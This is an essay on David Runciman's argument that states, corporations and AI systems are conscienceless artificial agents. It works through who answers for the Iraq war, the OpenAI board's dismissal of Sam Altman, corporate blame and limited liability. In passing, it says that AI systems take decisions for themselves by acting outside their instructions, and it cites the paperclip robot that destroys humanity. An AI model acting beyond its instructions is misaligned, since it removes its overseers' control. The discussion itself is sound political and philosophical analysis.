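# David Runciman on who is responsible when states, companies and AI systems decide

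## Runciman's claim that artificial agents act without a conscience

David Runciman, a British political theorist and historian of ideas, argues that states, corporations and AI systems belong in the same category because people made them, they act in the world in their own right, and they have no conscience. If he is right, the old political and legal question of who should answer for what such a thing does becomes harder and broader. The answer could be the humans inside it, the humans who built it, or the thing itself.

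Runciman taught politics at Cambridge for many years, and the London Review of Books' *David Runciman* page now lists him as an honorary professor there. In December 2017 he presented the argument at NeurIPS, the big annual machine learning conference, in a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017) at a symposium on kinds of intelligence. He made it again on a podcast, Azhar's *Superintelligence Already Rules the World* (2020), and at book length in *The Handover* (2023).

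### What makes something an artificial agent

Runciman uses "artificial agent" to mean something that people have made and that can then act in the world in its own right. Such an agent need not think. He points out that a thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why. Groups of people can also act together without deciding together, or decide without acting. In a management-training exercise he describes, a team has to cross an imaginary river (a conference-room carpet) using sheets of paper as islands. Nobody can get across alone, so the team must both form a kind of bridge and decide how to build it. Other groups combine only their strength or only their judgment. The builders of the pyramids used gangs of slaves for their combined strength and gave them no say in anything. A team of architects can decide everything jointly without doing any of the physical work.

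The separation allows Runciman to call the state an agent without first showing that it has a mind. He considers whether the state is a sort of AI and decides that the idea "doesn't fit", because a state is no smarter than its members. It outdoes them "in the realm of consequences", which he thinks is what the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes meant by calling the state an artificial person. Some sympathetic readers overlook this distinction, including Smith, who in *Cyborgs Old & New* describes the book's states and corporations as earlier "artificial intelligences" with their own ways of thinking. That is closer to how Runciman talked in 2017. In his London Review of Books account of the conference, he called corporations "another form of artificial thinking machine", then admitted a paragraph later that nobody really knows whether they think at all. His later view is better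 because it doesn't require showing that a company thinks, which is much harder to check than whether it signed a contract or spilled oil.

If acting is enough to make something an artificial agent, a thermostat seems to qualify, yet nobody wants to hold one responsible for a cold house. Runciman seems to need a category between a thermostat and a mind, and the closest he comes is the idea of a decision that cannot be reduced to what any individual put in. Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, complains that *The Handover* never properly defines "artificiality" and uses the word as if it meant "collective". Merion West's review of the book makes a similar complaint about "robot" and "state". Runciman does use these terms loosely, but "artificial" cannot mean "collective", because he applies it to AI systems, which are not collectives of people. "Made by people" is a better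 reading because it fits states, companies and AI systems.

Runciman considers the objection that states and corporations consist of human beings, so calling them agents is only a roundabout way of talking about those people. His first answer is that nobody can explain how modern states and corporations work, or how they came to dominate, by adding up the thoughts and actions of their members. (For example, a committee can reach a decision that none of its members supports.) He declines to say what the extra ingredient is, but suggests it could be a mind, a will or "a big, clunking fist". His second answer is that modern states and corporations work more or less regardless of who staffs them and where. Denmark and South Korea share few attributes but run on roughly the same blueprint. He does not count ancient Rome as a robot, although it was powerful and long-lived, because before the modern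 period it was very hard to transplant a model of collective life from one place to another.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Speaking to the journalist Helen Lewis that weekend, in the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), Runciman compared this to being fired by ChatGPT. He said Altman could be the cleverest man in the world and still lose his job because a tiny board had a majority against him. Altman's return within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, complicates the example, since it shows that the people in a company can sometimes override its formal decisions.

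Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, thinks the comparison fails here because states and corporations cannot exist apart from people, whereas AI increasingly can. Runciman does not dispute this. He writes that states and corporations have so far been unable to escape their human make-up entirely, and Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Handover* quotes him as saying of the state that humans "are the source of its ability to function". Donoghue's point seems weak as an objection to calling states agents, since a thing can depend on its parts and still do what no part does. It is a stronger objection to the claim about conscience, because the parts of a state, unlike those of a computer, have consciences.

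### "A conscience, a heart, a soul"

*The Handover* opens with a world of superhuman machines that make people richer and healthier. Runciman calls these machines "fundamentally inhuman" because they lack the essence of what makes people who they are: "Call it a conscience. Call it a heart. Call it a soul." He is describing states and corporations, though he does not say so at first. Two pages later he applies the same words to AI, predicting that the new machines will lack "a conscience, a heart, a soul" for now "and probably for ever". His claim therefore covers all three kinds of agent, but he says how long the lack will last only in the case of AI.

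Runciman offers very little support for the forecast beyond the remark that "these are just machines". He doesn't define a conscience either, and his repeated "call it" suggests that he does not much mind whether the reader picks that word or another, such as "heart". The choice matters for questions of blame. A conscience, in the relevant sense, is the capacity to judge one's own acts wrong and to be held back by that judgement. Having a heart presumably means feeling for others, and a person may feel for his victims without being held back from harming them.

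At the 2017 conference, Runciman heard Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, present AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess and would give up a rook for no apparent gain. Runciman wrote in the London Review of Books that AlphaZero presumably did not know the meaning of sacrifice, "which is why it found making sacrifices so easy". He describes the state in similar terms in the Lewis and Runciman conversation, saying that it has no feelings or passions and neither believes in God nor disbelieves. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a similar argument about corporations, which the historian Jill Lepore retells in Scientific American. Chiang argues that the modern corporation already pursues its goal without remorse or pity, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary robot that destroys humanity in order to make paper clips.

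Runciman sees benefits as well as a defect in this coldness. Hobbes wrote just after the Thirty Years War, an appallingly cruel religious war, and an impersonal state was attractive because it would not share anyone's passions. Runciman thinks the bargain worked. He told Lewis that personal politics is "inefficient and corrupt and dangerous", and he complains that Donald Trump makes the impersonal machine personal. Conscience has led people into war as well as kept them out of it.

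But even if a state has no conscience, the people who run it do, and they may refuse to carry out its decisions. Runciman's remarks on nuclear weapons depend on this. He argues that mutual deterrence is a game of chicken, in which a government gains an edge by showing that it has taken humans out of the process, because a robot "won't have qualms". Lewis answered with an old thought experiment in which the launch code sits inside a bodyguard's heart, so that a president who wanted to kill 80,000 people would first have to cut the bodyguard open. Both assume that human scruples still restrain the state from within. Donoghue's distinction between states and AI therefore matters to Runciman's subject, because a government that replaces officials with software removes the only consciences it had. This is more worrying than the idea that the three kinds of agent are alike, and Runciman comes close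 to it when he asks what would happen if the power of the state joined the power of the computer in ways nobody could control.

Runciman names two dangers, which have different consequences for blame. One is that "conscienceless, heartless, soulless human beings" will use the machines, in which case somebody is to blame, even if he is hard to catch. The other, which Runciman calls "more frightening still", is that the machines will start taking decisions for themselves, as AI systems do when they act outside their instructions. Merion West's reviewer reads the whole book as a plea to rein in the "sociopaths and psychopaths" who control the technology. That is a possible reading of its politics, but Runciman himself considers human misuse the lesser danger.

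Ordinary people with ordinary consciences can also hide behind a machine, a danger that fits neither description. Malik (2023), in *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, writes about "the problem of blaming machines for human decisions". His example is Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man whom police in Georgia arrested on warrants from Louisiana for two thefts in New Orleans. Reid had never been to Louisiana, and he spent six days in jail. Malik worries that talk of machines deciding things gives humans an excuse, which is nearly the reverse of Runciman's worry.

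### Letting them off the hook

Runciman begins his argument about blame by noting that a state can do things no individual could, and can keep doing them after everyone who chose them is dead. Publishers Weekly's notice of *The Handover* mentions the same two features, describing purposes that outlive humans and decisions too difficult for any individual. (Profile Books' page for the book goes further, claiming that these entities "need never die", but Runciman writes that all of them eventually must.) He concludes that if the world ends, whether in a war or because consumption has made it uninhabitable, "it won't really be us who did it"; states and corporations will have done it. He warns that the more these agents resemble people, the more people should look for the differences, or they risk "letting them off the hook for the choices they make on our behalf".

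In his conversation with Lewis, Runciman says he expects that survivors of a nuclear war would blame a mad leader. But a leader's red button, he argues, does something only because a whole bureaucracy stands behind it. On climate change, he cites an estimate that 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for about 70 per cent of carbon emissions, though he says he is unsure of its accuracy. Changing everyone's habits is very hard, but he thinks rewiring 100 corporations would not be, except politically.

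Scale alone cannot support the argument, since a careless camper who burns down a forest is still the one who did it. The argument also needs Runciman's other claim, that the decision belongs to the organisation and would survive a change of personnel. His best example is Uber. People who disliked the taxi company blamed its co-founder, Travis Kalanick, for its conduct and tried to punish him. Runciman wrote in the London Review of Books that Kalanick was about to sell $1.4 billion of shares, and that in any case "he goes, but the business goes on".

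Sometimes, however, one person really is to blame. Lewis observed that people would like Mark Zuckerberg to be sitting at Facebook with a big dial marked "racism", when in truth there is a chaotic system that no one fully understands. Later in the same conversation, she said that Elon Musk had been turning such a dial after buying Twitter and altering its algorithm. It seems necessary to judge case by case whether a decision was the organisation's or one man's.

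Eagleton objects to Runciman's claim that "we" handed over control to states, asking whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. In his view, states served a particular class, and the transfer of control was "not a handover, but a smash-and-grab". If so, blaming states rather than "us" excuses identifiable people. This is a good objection to Runciman's sentence about the end of the world, but it weakens his warning less, since one can blame the people who profited and still hold the state to account. Runciman does not absolve people either. Asked whether AI is good or bad, he replied that it depends on how people design the institutions that control it, which returns much of the responsibility to them as designers.

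To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and deserve reproach. Reproach normally presupposes that they could have seen the wrong and held back, and that ability is very nearly what a conscience is. (People do blame humans who have no conscience, though philosophers disagree about whether they should.) An agent without a conscience would therefore never have been open to blame, so there would be no blame to excuse it from. Runciman knew the legal form of this problem. In his 2018 essay he quoted the eighteenth-century jurist Edward Thurlow, who said that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned".

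### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the puzzle is that the word "responsible" can mean at least four things. Suppose a woman goes away for the weekend and leaves her dog, which has never bitten anyone, with her brother. A visitor ignores the notice on the gate and leaves the gate open, and the dog gets out and bites the postman.

The dog caused the harm, and the open gate contributed. The dog does not deserve blame, because it could not have judged the bite to be wrong. The visitor deserves blame for ignoring the notice, though if the latch had snapped instead, there might have been nobody to blame. The brother is accountable because he had charge of the dog, so he owes the postman an explanation and must face the consequences if it is poor. The woman was miles away and did nothing wrong, but she may well be liable, meaning that the law makes her pay, since in many places a dog's owner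 must pay for a bite even if she was not careless.

On this division, "It won't really be us who did it" is a claim about causing. The question Runciman took to the 2017 conference, how to hold artificial decision-makers to account, is about accountability, and he returns to it in the later part of the book. Eagleton quotes him there as saying that giving AIs more political power would bring "better answers" but "worse accountability". An agent without a conscience can still owe an explanation, provided that somebody can give it. Thurlow was too gloomy about liability, because courts can take a corporation's money even though it has no body. Runciman describes three centuries of worry that produced an "enormous patchwork of laws and regulations" but little understanding of what goes on inside the corporate mind, and the law could make companies pay without that understanding.

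So the warning makes sense if it concerns explanation and payment, but not, or not yet, if it concerns blame. How much that matters depends on what people want blame for. If they want to prevent a repetition, a large enough fine may work as well as remorse. But if the postman wants whoever hurt him to recognise that it was wrong, he won't get that from the dog or, on Runciman's account, from a state, a company or a machine.

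## A state's decision: who answers for a war

In March 2003, British forces joined the American invasion of Iraq. The prime minister, Tony Blair, had argued that Saddam Hussein's government had weapons of mass destruction, and the House of Commons voted for the war. The weapons he described were never found. If the war was wrong, the responsibility might lie with Blair, the United Kingdom, or the citizens in whose name he acted, many of whom had opposed it.

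### Blair's good intentions

Blair is the easiest of them to blame, because he has a conscience and talked about it often. Runciman's essays on him from those years became a book, *The Politics of Good Intentions* (2006). Runciman told an interviewer that he did not doubt the "bona fides" of Blair or of George W. Bush, but he objected to Blair offering his intentions as a justification.

In a 2003 essay in the London Review of Books, Runciman compares the Iraq war with the British invasion of Abyssinia in 1867–68. Benjamin Disraeli's government sent an army to free nine hostages. The army freed them, burned the town and went home, and Disraeli told the Commons that "we have asserted the purity of our purpose". Purity of purpose seems to be compatible with almost any policy, since Disraeli proved his by leaving, while Blair could prove his only by staying to repair the damage. Staying exposed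 Blair to the charge of imperialism that Disraeli, an avowed imperialist, had escaped.

Runciman takes his standard of political responsibility from the German sociologist Max Weber, who lectured on politics as a vocation to students in Munich in January 1919. Bavaria's leader, Kurt Eisner, was then holding on to office on the basis of his moral mission, although his party had won only three of 180 seats. An aristocrat shot him dead the next month, and thousands died in the terror that followed. Weber thought it childish to expect only good to come from good. In his view, a responsible politician accepts the unintended but foreseeable results of his decisions as his own, and keeps his suffering over them to himself.

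Runciman argues that Blair turned that private burden into a public defence. During the Kosovo war in 1999, Blair told the Commons that allied bombs killed civilians by error, whereas Serb paramilitaries killed them deliberately. "We regret them, and we take precautions to avoid them," he said of the civilian deaths. Runciman gives little weight to the precautions, because the planes flew high to avoid Serb artillery, which made targets harder to identify. Regret is a better sign of responsibility, but it cannot make a bombing right, and Blair weakened his own by calling the deaths errors, which left him with less to regret. His reasoning is also circular, because it relies on the allies' good intentions to show that they did not mean to kill civilians, and on the claim that they did not mean to kill civilians to show that their intentions were good.

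A year after the invasion of Iraq, Blair defended it by arguing that global terrorism was a "real and existential" threat that politicians had to confront "whatever the political cost" (Runciman, 2004, *The Precautionary Principle*). Although Blair would suffer the political damage, most of the war's other harm would fall on Iraqis.

None of this shows that Blair was insincere, but his sincerity affects only how harshly people should reproach him. If he had taken the decision lightly, the United Kingdom would still have invaded Iraq, and it would owe just as much to anyone whose house it destroyed.

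Sincerity doesn't clear Blair either. Newey (2016), in *Yes, it was Blair's fault*, notes that the official Chilcot inquiry found that Blair had overstated the case for war, especially how imminent the threat was. A man can sincerely believe a conclusion and still exaggerate the evidence for it. This exaggeration is probably the best ground for blaming Blair, because we can judge it without knowing what he privately believed.

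The decision also seems to have been unusually personal. The Irish Times' *In a time of terror* describes the Blair of Runciman's essays as ignoring the opinion of his people and his colleagues. Runciman mentions that Blair's supporters liked to remind the press that Gordon Brown, his most likely successor, did not really "do war". If they were right, Britain might not have joined the war under a new prime minister, though the Americans would presumably have invaded anyway. Yet the United Kingdom still went to war as a state, since Blair could not have sent a single soldier as a private citizen. Hobbes tried to explain how one man's act becomes the act of a state.

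### How subjects come to own a war

Hobbes gives his explanation in chapters 16 to 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), using terms from the theatre. An actor speaks or acts on another's behalf, and an author owns those words and deeds, much as people own goods. In *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, the historian Skinner (1999) traces the idea to Roman law, under which a shipowner who appointed a captain was bound by what the captain did for him.

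For Hobbes, authority is the right to do an act, and an actor has it only if someone who already had that right commissions him. If a captain buys rope under a shipowner's commission, the shipowner owes the rope-maker, but if an impostor buys it, only the impostor does. Hobbes calls the person who gives the commission the author. By giving it, the author becomes obliged to accept the consequences as his own and to leave the actor free to use the right.

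Hobbes then applies this to a crowd of people with no government. A crowd cannot commission anybody, because it is many people. But each member can agree with every other member to appoint one man or one assembly to act for them all, and having a single representative makes them one person. Hobbes calls this person the state, and the man or assembly that acts for it the sovereign.

Every subject is therefore an author of everything the sovereign does. In *Reply to Critics by Sean Fleming (5)*, the political theorist quotes the conclusion from chapter 18 that a subject who complains of injury from his sovereign is complaining of his own act, and "ought not to accuse any man but himselfe". Injury here means an act done without right. A sovereign can harm a subject, for instance by sending the subject's son to die in a war, but cannot injure him, because the subject gave the sovereign the right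 to act.

On this theory, even someone who marched through London against the Iraq war was an author of the invasion, because Hobbes's subjects authorise the sovereign without limit and in advance, rather than one decision at a time. An Iraqi never authorised the British government to do anything, so Hobbes's argument gives him no reason to accuse himself. But Hobbes also thought that nobody has the authority over states to hold them to anything.

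The American philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to the idea of owning another's act. If a master tells his servant to pay a stranger, the master loses the same money as if he had paid in person, but he did not in fact act. Skinner answers that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master must take responsibility for the payment. This is a good answer, but it means Hobbes can prove at most that the marcher must bear some of the consequences of the invasion. It does not settle whether she did wrong, given that she had tried to stop it.

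### The bridge, the hospital and the state

A shipowner can give orders, but many of the things that people act for cannot. Hobbes's examples are a church, a hospital and a bridge. A bridge cannot appoint an overseer, so its proprietor appoints one, who can then act in the bridge's name. Hobbes later wrote that even an inanimate thing can own property and go to court in this way. If the master of a hospital orders beds, the hospital owes the money.

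Hobbes says the state likewise has no capacity "to doe any thing" except through its representative. Skinner and Runciman disagree about what kind of person this makes it. In *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), Runciman took Hobbes's "artificial person" to be the representative, which makes the sovereign artificial and leaves the state a person only "by fiction". Skinner replies that the sentence in *Leviathan* is ambiguous and that Hobbes settled it in his later Latin works, where the artificial person is the one represented. Skinner calls the state a "purely artificial person", meaning one that can act only through others and cannot choose them. He argues that an authorised overseer's acts truly belong to the bridge, whereas the acts of an actor playing Agamemnon belong to Agamemnon only by make-believe.

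Runciman replied to Skinner in the same journal, maintaining that Hobbes's state is a "person by fiction". The English text of *Leviathan* gives him some support, because Hobbes introduces the bridge and the hospital as things that can be "represented by Fiction", a phrase Skinner has to call misleading. Fleming thinks that Runciman's conclusion is right but his argument is faulty, because Runciman held that all persons are representatives and yet counted states as persons although they represent nobody.

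If Skinner is right, "the United Kingdom invaded Iraq" is literally true, and the state is responsible for the invasion. If Runciman is right, the sentence seems closer to something people agree to treat as true, and the state's responsibility depends on their still agreeing when payment is due. That could matter a good deal to a creditor. It matters less for blame, because neither a hospital nor a character in a play could have reconsidered what someone did in its name. The New Yorker has quoted Runciman's description of states as "persons without scruples", which fits either reading of Hobbes. On that description, a state can owe things because it is a person, but reproaching it is pointless because it has no scruples.

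However, the phrase "by fiction" sits awkwardly with Runciman's view in *The Handover* that the state acts in its own right, which nobody would say of a bridge. Runciman answers this with the older meaning of "person", a mask. The mask and the human behind it together make a creature that is more than either. This fits Blair quite well, since neither the man without the office nor the office without a man could have ordered an invasion. But the creature then includes somebody with a conscience. Runciman could reply that the state is a machine built to run whether a wise man or a fool is in charge, so it cannot rely on the conscience of whoever wears the mask.

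Runciman also wrote a chapter called "Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Representing the State". It appeared in *Can Institutions Have Responsibilities?* (Erskine, 2004), a volume on whether formal organisations can bear duties and blame as individual people do, which includes the Kosovo campaign among its cases. Representing the state is a practical problem as well as a puzzle about Hobbes, because a state can answer for a war only if somebody speaks for it. Often that is the person who took it to war, or a successor who had nothing to do with it.

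### Acts without intentions

People hold states responsible all the time. In *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming gives the examples of Britain signing a trade agreement and Lebanon being deep in debt. Fleming (2017), in *Moral Agents and Legal Persons*, distinguishes two theories of why this makes sense. The agential theory treats states as moral agents, much like human beings, so a state can be guilty of a war as a person can be guilty of a murder. The functional theory treats states as legal persons, so a state answers for its officials roughly as an employer pays for an employee's mistakes.

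In *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), Fleming rejects both in favour of a revised version of Hobbes's theory, in which a state is like a character played by officials. He says that a state is not an agent, because it has no will apart from the will of those who govern it, and that it is not like an employer, because it cannot appoint its own government. An act by an authorised official belongs to the state. But the official has to explain the act, because a character cannot speak for itself, and only the official can be guilty of it.

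Fleming's argument about guilt depends on a difference between acts and intentions. Suppose a man asks an estate agent to buy him a house and does not care about the colour. The agent likes red and buys a red one. The man has bought a red house, but he did not intend to buy a red one. Now suppose that the agent, while selling the man's old house, knowingly passes on a forged deed that the man believes is genuine. The man has passed on a forged deed and may have to make good the loss, but only the agent meant to deceive. Guilt requires a wrongful intention as well as a wrongful act, and Fleming concludes that a representative can pass on the act but not the intention. When a soldier deliberately kills a civilian, the killing therefore counts as the state's act, but the guilt is the soldier's. International law fits this fairly well, since the United Nations' articles on state responsibility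 require states to repair wrongs but do not mention guilt or punishment.

On this theory, the United Kingdom invaded Iraq and owes whatever repair is due, while Blair and his ministers owe the explanation and bear any guilt. Fleming's critic Philippe Crignon objects that doing wrong implies being culpable, so if the state did wrong, it must be culpable too. His objection seems mistaken, since the man with the forged deed did something wrong without being at fault.

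A more serious difficulty is that an estate agent is one person with one set of intentions, while a cabinet, like any committee, may arrive at a policy that none of its members intended. In that case, there may be no minister with a guilty intention. Defenders of the agential theory could say that the intention belongs to the group. Fleming, however, has to say that nobody is guilty, or that the ministers are guilty of something else, such as carelessness. This hardly affects Iraq, where Blair plainly intended the invasion, but it could affect a war that a government enters without any minister intending it.

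### Citizens who opposed the war

Fleming also drops Hobbes's view that subjects authorise everything, unanimously and for ever. He thinks authorisation is temporary, conditional and partial, because some people refuse it and young children cannot give it. To act for its state, a government needs only enough subjects who accept it as legitimate, and it does not have to be good. If only decent governments could act for their states, he points out, no state would ever be responsible for an atrocity. He therefore attributes the crimes of Argentina's last military regime to Argentina.

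By this standard Blair's government could certainly act for the United Kingdom, and the marcher's refusal does not make the invasion any less British. It is harder to explain why she should help to pay for it. Anna Stilz, a political theorist who uses the Iraq war as her main example, argues that citizens of a state that protects their equal freedom have reason to act on its judgements instead of their own. If such a state reasonably but wrongly concludes that it faces a dangerous regime and goes to war, its citizens share the liability. Stilz means that they share the task of putting things right, not that they are guilty.

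*Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) accepts Stilz's theory but argues that it does not apply to the invasion of Iraq. The theory covers only acts that are unjustified but excusable, such as an honest mistake about a threat, and the article argues that the invasion was not excusable. It also questions whether any war in recorded history meets the condition. If Chilcot was right that Blair overstated the threat, the objection about Iraq is strong.

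But it has the odd result that the less excuse a state has, the less its citizens owe to the people it has harmed, which an Iraqi with a ruined house would find hard to accept. In practice, states pay without any such test. Iraq finished compensating Kuwait for the 1990 invasion only in 2022, long after Saddam's death. The Iraqis who bore the cost were also his victims, and had never had a free vote on whether he should rule them. The payments make sense as a debt of the state of Iraq, and it would be absurd to treat them as a sign that those Iraqis had done wrong. The marcher's taxes can be understood in the same way, though she may fairly resent paying them and blame Blair.

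### Whose state was it?

Eagleton distrusts this way of talking because an impersonal state can conceal whose interests it serves. His objection to the word "artificial" is easier to answer. Runciman notes that "made not born" was the standard description of automata, the self-moving machines to which Hobbes compared the state.

Eagleton's objection that states served a particular class is harder to answer. He means that they forced markets open for investors and used coercion to secure cheap labour. Runciman is less naive about this than Eagleton suggests. He lists colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations have unleashed. He compares the migrant workers who built Qatar's World Cup stadiums to construction materials, and remarks that groups often make others bear the burden of getting what they want.

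However, Runciman also describes Hobbes's state as a machine whose human parts "join in willingly", which is not true of a colony. Hobbes's own answer for conquered peoples was grim. He held that a promise made under threat still binds, so people who submit to a conqueror have authorised him. Few readers today would accept that an Indian farmer under British rule had authorised his own taxation, and Runciman's text contains no better answer.

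The Iraq war shows the same weakness. Eagleton reports that *The Handover* credits the British public with disbelieving the story about Iraq's weapons, but denies that crowds are good at judging questions like the war's wider consequences. He takes this to mean that such decisions are best left to the state and its representatives. That may be unfair, because someone can doubt the wisdom of crowds without trusting prime ministers. But Eagleton's question about whose interests the state serves still needs an answer, and Hobbes's scheme doesn't address it. The scheme covers those who authorise a war and those who carry it out, but not a contractor who did neither and made a fortune from it.

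## A company's decision: the directors, the owners or the firm

### Who dismissed Sam Altman?

Runciman compared Sam Altman's dismissal to being fired by ChatGPT, meaning that OpenAI's internal rules had produced the result. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Fortune (2023) reported that the main investors had no power on that board, and Runciman notes that Microsoft learned of the decision one minute before Altman was fired.

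The board was small enough for one person to decide the outcome. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists six directors, of whom three worked for OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three were outsiders. The outsiders needed one more vote, which Sutskever gave them. If a few investors had also sat on the board, the same four people would probably have lost.

Runciman told Lewis that people look for a human decision-maker in such cases because "we're more comfortable with that". But OpenAI did have human decision-makers, the four directors who dismissed Altman. The rules allowed them to dismiss him but did not require it. They said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, treats as almost no explanation. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's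 executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. By staying silent about their reasons, the directors themselves failed to be accountable.

Sutskever helped make the decision to remove Altman, then days later signed the staff letter that brought Altman back. This fits Runciman's remark that everyone has come out of a meeting wondering how the result happened, despite having been in the room.

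Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded from Altman's return that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". If so, the formal rules mattered only until they got in the way of making money. Later events fit Runciman's view better. All but one of the directors who had voted against Altman left, and in October 2025 the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. People would hardly have spent so long renegotiating rules that didn't matter. But the people who renegotiated them share responsibility for what the new rules produce.

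### A decision that every member opposes

OpenAI's directors got what they voted for, though only for a few days. To support his larger claim that an organisation can decide something in its own right, Runciman needs a case in which the decision differs from what the members want. The philosopher Philip Pettit provides one in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). He imagines a company owned by its employees, who are considering whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them judge as follows.

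| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Forgo the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Even if nobody reasons badly, the outcome can depend on which questions the chair puts to a vote. If she takes a show of hands on each of the first three questions and works out the answer to the last from those results, the employees lose their pay rise, although all three voters think the employees should keep it. If she asks only the last question, they keep it.

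Pettit developed the example from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in courts with several judges. If the employees settle the last question by a vote, the group accepts every reason for the sacrifice but refuses to make it, so it can't coherently explain its decision. Pettit argues that a group can follow its members' opinions on each question or keep its own views consistent, but cannot be sure of doing both.

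The votes can also take place at separate meetings. A board might decide in January that a chemical is dangerous, in March that a filter would work and in June that the company can afford one, with a different majority each time. The board is then committed to a filter that no director wants, unless it reverses an earlier vote. This is closer to how companies work, and it makes the problem much harder to dismiss as a product of how the votes are set out in a table.

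Pettit concludes that a group that holds itself to its past judgements has a mind of its own, though he denies that it has a collective consciousness. He contrasts his view with older doctrines that reject common sense, citing Runciman's 1997 book, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State*. Pettit's collaborator Christian List also treats firms as real agents, arguing that economists need the idea to explain what firms do (List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*).

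The example is good evidence that a meeting can reach a decision that nobody wanted, but weaker evidence that nobody is responsible for it. Somebody chose to put three questions to the meeting rather than one, and if the chair knew how people would vote, she more or less made the decision herself.

### Can a company deserve blame?

Pettit thinks that a group of this kind can itself be responsible. In later work he sets three conditions for holding anyone responsible. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge which is better, and be able to act on that judgement. A company often faces such choices. Its board can vote on whether a plan is wrong, as it votes on whether a plan is affordable. It can then act on its judgement by giving the job to an employee, or to someone else if that employee refuses.

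If Pettit is right, and a conscience need not involve feeling, then a company can have one and Runciman is too quick to deny it. OpenAI's old structure looks like an attempt to give the company a conscience. Lewis said its directors were there to guard the integrity of the product and, though hardly anyone said so aloud, to make sure it didn't kill everybody. It is unclear whether they were doing that job when they dismissed Altman, since their stated reason concerned his candour. But most of them were gone within days, which suggests that a company can replace an inconvenient conscience more easily than a person can.

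Pettit also makes the practical argument that if only individuals can be to blame, nobody will be to blame for some harms, and people will have a reason to organise their businesses to bring that about. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed because the law at the time required a guilty individual senior enough to count as the company's own mind. On Pettit's view, the company itself could be to blame without such an individual.

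The usual objection is that a company cannot go to prison, so its punishment falls on other people. If a ferry company pays a £10 million fine, its shareholders receive less and some of its stewards may lose their jobs, though most of these people had nothing to do with the bow doors. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* rejects corporate moral responsibility altogether, arguing that it achieves nothing useful that other means could not and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

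The claim about usefulness is partly right. A court can order compensation, and a regulator can insist on warning lights for bow doors, without blaming the company. But the passengers' families may want a verdict as well as compensation, and a verdict does not in itself put any employee out of work. The objection about innocent people is also stronger for employees than for shareholders, who received the profits from ferries that sailed on time. A court could order the company to issue new shares to the victims, which would reduce the value of the existing shares without taking money from the payroll.

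### Limited liability

The law already protects shareholders from having to pay for much of the harm their companies do. Suppose a woman buys £1,000 of shares in a chemical company. The company poisons a river and owes the farmers downstream £50 million, but its assets sell for only £20 million. The farmers never receive the other £30 million. The woman loses only her £1,000, even if she has received £3,000 in dividends. If she had been a partner in an ordinary partnership, the farmers could have made a claim against her house.

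This is limited liability, which LPE Project's *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* contrasts with a less familiar rule, entity shielding, that protects a company's property from its owners' creditors. If the woman goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's vats. Together, the two rules give the company its own debts and property, which is a large part of what makes it legally separate from its owners.

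Limited liability allows people to invest in businesses they cannot monitor. It also seems fair to a bank, which knows about the limit before it lends and can charge more interest or ask for a guarantee. The farmers had no chance to protect themselves in these ways. Like the Iraqis, who never authorised the British government to do anything, they suffer from an arrangement that other people made.

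Tax Research UK's *Does limited liability protect the rich* (2026) argues that when a corporation causes damage, "responsibility is diluted or disappears". It proposes that companies accept more transparency and regulation in return for limited liability, which seems reasonable, but it doesn't propose that pensioners should lose their homes because they own shares. *How to make corporations accountable* (2023), from the Institute of Employment Rights, a British think tank, goes further and blames limited liability for the fact that neither owners nor top executives are legally responsible for what corporations do. That is wrong about executives. Limited liability protects shareholders' money, and a director who orders her staff to dump poison may still face a lawsuit or a prosecution. The usual difficulty is proving that she gave the order. Runciman remarks in *The Handover* that when boards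 have to get rid of someone, they try to make sure it is not one of their own members.

### A hundred companies and their customers

Runciman's own example of corporate harm is climate change. He said, with some hedging, that 100 corporations are responsible for about 70 per cent of carbon emissions. The estimate probably comes from a 2017 report, based on the Carbon Majors database, that linked 100 fossil-fuel producers to 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse-gas emissions since 1988.

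More recent figures are similar. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for more than half of the world's fossil carbon emissions, down from 36 the year before, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. Carbon Majors traces 69 per cent of fossil-fuel and cement emissions since the Industrial Revolution to 180 producers. Runciman's number is therefore about right for fossil-fuel producers, though not for corporations in general or for every source of carbon.

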